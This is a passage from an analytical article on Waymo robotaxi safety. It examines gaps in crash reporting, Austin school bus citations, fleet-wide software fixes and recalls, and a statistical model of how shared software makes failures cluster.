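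Companies also don't have to report how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but according to IIHS its competitors don't, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. IIHS had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and read the crash descriptions one by one before it could compare Waymo with human drivers. Its president, David Harkey, said the reporting system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets expand.

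California's new reports on immobilized cars and its notices of noncompliance come closer to the data needed for this comparison, but the reports leave out cars that block an ambulance and then drive on by themselves. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of emergency scenes that the cars passed without trouble, which neither source includes.

### Do people learn faster than a fleet?

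A common argument against driverless cars is that a person who gets a ticket learns from it, while a fleet keeps making the same mistake. Pickford told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 percent of people who received a stop-arm citation in the first semester did not receive a second one. Waymo had received 24 stop-arm citations. Koopman concludes that people seem to be "more trainable than a Waymo robotaxi".

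The 98 percent figure is much weaker evidence of learning than it seems. Koopman estimates that about 1 percent of Austin's human drivers received a citation. If citations were random and nobody learned from them, a cited driver would have, on average, half the semester left to get another. About 0.5 percent of cited drivers would then get a second citation, and 99.5 percent would not. The actual repeat rate of 2 percent is higher, probably because some people meet a school bus every morning and others almost never do. To show learning, the district would have to compare how often the same drivers passed buses before and after their first ticket.

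The comparison with Waymo is also uneven. A person usually drives one car at a time, whereas Waymo's 24 citations were spread over a fleet of 100 to 200 cars. Still, it's fair to expect more of the company than of 200 unrelated drivers, because one citation could lead it to correct every car in the fleet.

Other evidence on whether people respond to citations is mixed. Westchester County, in New York State, reports that illegal passing fell by nearly 24 percent under a bus camera program that began in October 2024. Figures from Austin don't show whether drivers there improved. Kris Hafezizadeh, the school district's transportation director, told School Transportation News that violations had fallen from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 since the cameras arrived. But the district had already issued more than 7,000 citations by the middle of January, so the lower figure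 seems to cover only half a school year. At the pace Harris reports, a full year would bring about 13,000. The cameras may also catch passes that earlier counts missed.

The rate of known passes by Waymo's cars in Austin fell by about two thirds after the November fix. That is a larger drop than Westchester's, though the numbers are small. But Waymo did not finish installing the fix until three months after the first pass, and its cars were still passing buses in March.

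People and driverless cars also need different kinds of correction. In a NHTSA study that Harris cites, over 30 percent of the drivers who passed school buses didn't care, 25 percent were in a hurry and 24 percent didn't know the law. A $300 ticket can deter the first two groups and teach the third the law. A car that fails to recognize the bus's signals needs new software, so a ticket helps only if it leads engineers to find the fault.

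Waymo did not address repeat offenses in its reply to the district. In the statement that FOX 7 Austin published, the company said its cars had one twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians as human drivers, and that it had seen "material improvement" since its software update. It also said it was "invested in demonstrating" better performance than people around school buses. Koopman points out that Waymo did not say it had achieved this.

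### Is a fault fixed once fixed everywhere?

Defenders of driverless cars argue that shared software is an advantage, because a company can correct every car at once. No one can do that with human drivers, and each year a new group of teenagers has to learn the same rules.

Waymo has repaired some faults through software updates. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the company recalled 1,212 cars that could hit gates, chains and similar barriers, though it had already dealt with the problem in an update the previous November. Waymo installed its fix for the school bus failures on more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks.

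But an update can reach every car without fixing the fault. Claims Journal reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update meant to prevent them. Waymo updated its software for freeway construction zones in the summer, but its cars still entered closed lanes in the fall. One update can end a failure that has a single cause, but both of these failures seem to have had several.

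An update can also spread a new fault to 3,000 cars overnight, which doesn't happen when a human driver picks up a bad habit. Waymo's August 2025 software release made its cars worse around school buses, and the company had installed it on most of the fleet before noticing the problem.

### How shared software makes errors correlated

Two drivers' errors are correlated if one is more likely to make an error when the other does. Suppose five drivers reach an intersection where a police officer is waving them through a red light, and each has a 10 percent chance of not understanding and staying put. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five stay put is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. If five driverless cars run the same software and always respond identically, the chance is one in ten. At Sixth and Guadalupe in Austin, four or five Waymo cars stayed put at the same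 time.

The average number of failures is the same in both cases, half a car per group of five, so an ordinary failure rate doesn't reveal the difference. The difference is in how failures cluster. For *n* cars that each fail with probability *p*, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*].

If 100 cars each have a 1 percent chance of failure, one will fail on average. The standard deviation is about 1 if the errors are independent, 3.3 if their correlation is 0.1, and 10 if the cars always fail together.

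When driverless cars fail in clusters, the harm can grow faster than the number of cars. An ambulance can often get around one stalled car, but five may close the street. During San Francisco's power outage, hundreds of cars needed help from the same remote staff at once, so each had to wait longer. A fleet could therefore fail as often as human drivers on average and still cause much more trouble in an emergency.

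Real cars with the same software don't always fail together, because each has a different view of the scene. Most of Waymo's cars presumably stopped correctly for school buses on the same mornings that others drove past them. Cars are probably most likely to fail together when they are in the same place at the same time. Cars across the country also fail together when the fault is in a rule they all follow. According to Rivers, both of Waymo's November 2026 recalls appear to cover the entire fleet, including two generations of its driving system.

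One benefit of correlated errors is that a single well-recorded failure can reveal a fault in thousands of cars. Companies can look for such failures by trying new software on a few cars first. But if a release makes cars pass one stopped school bus in 100, the trial cars have to meet about 300 buses for a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once. Few trials would include 300 armed arrests, so companies have to rely on simulation or staged tests for the rarest scenes.
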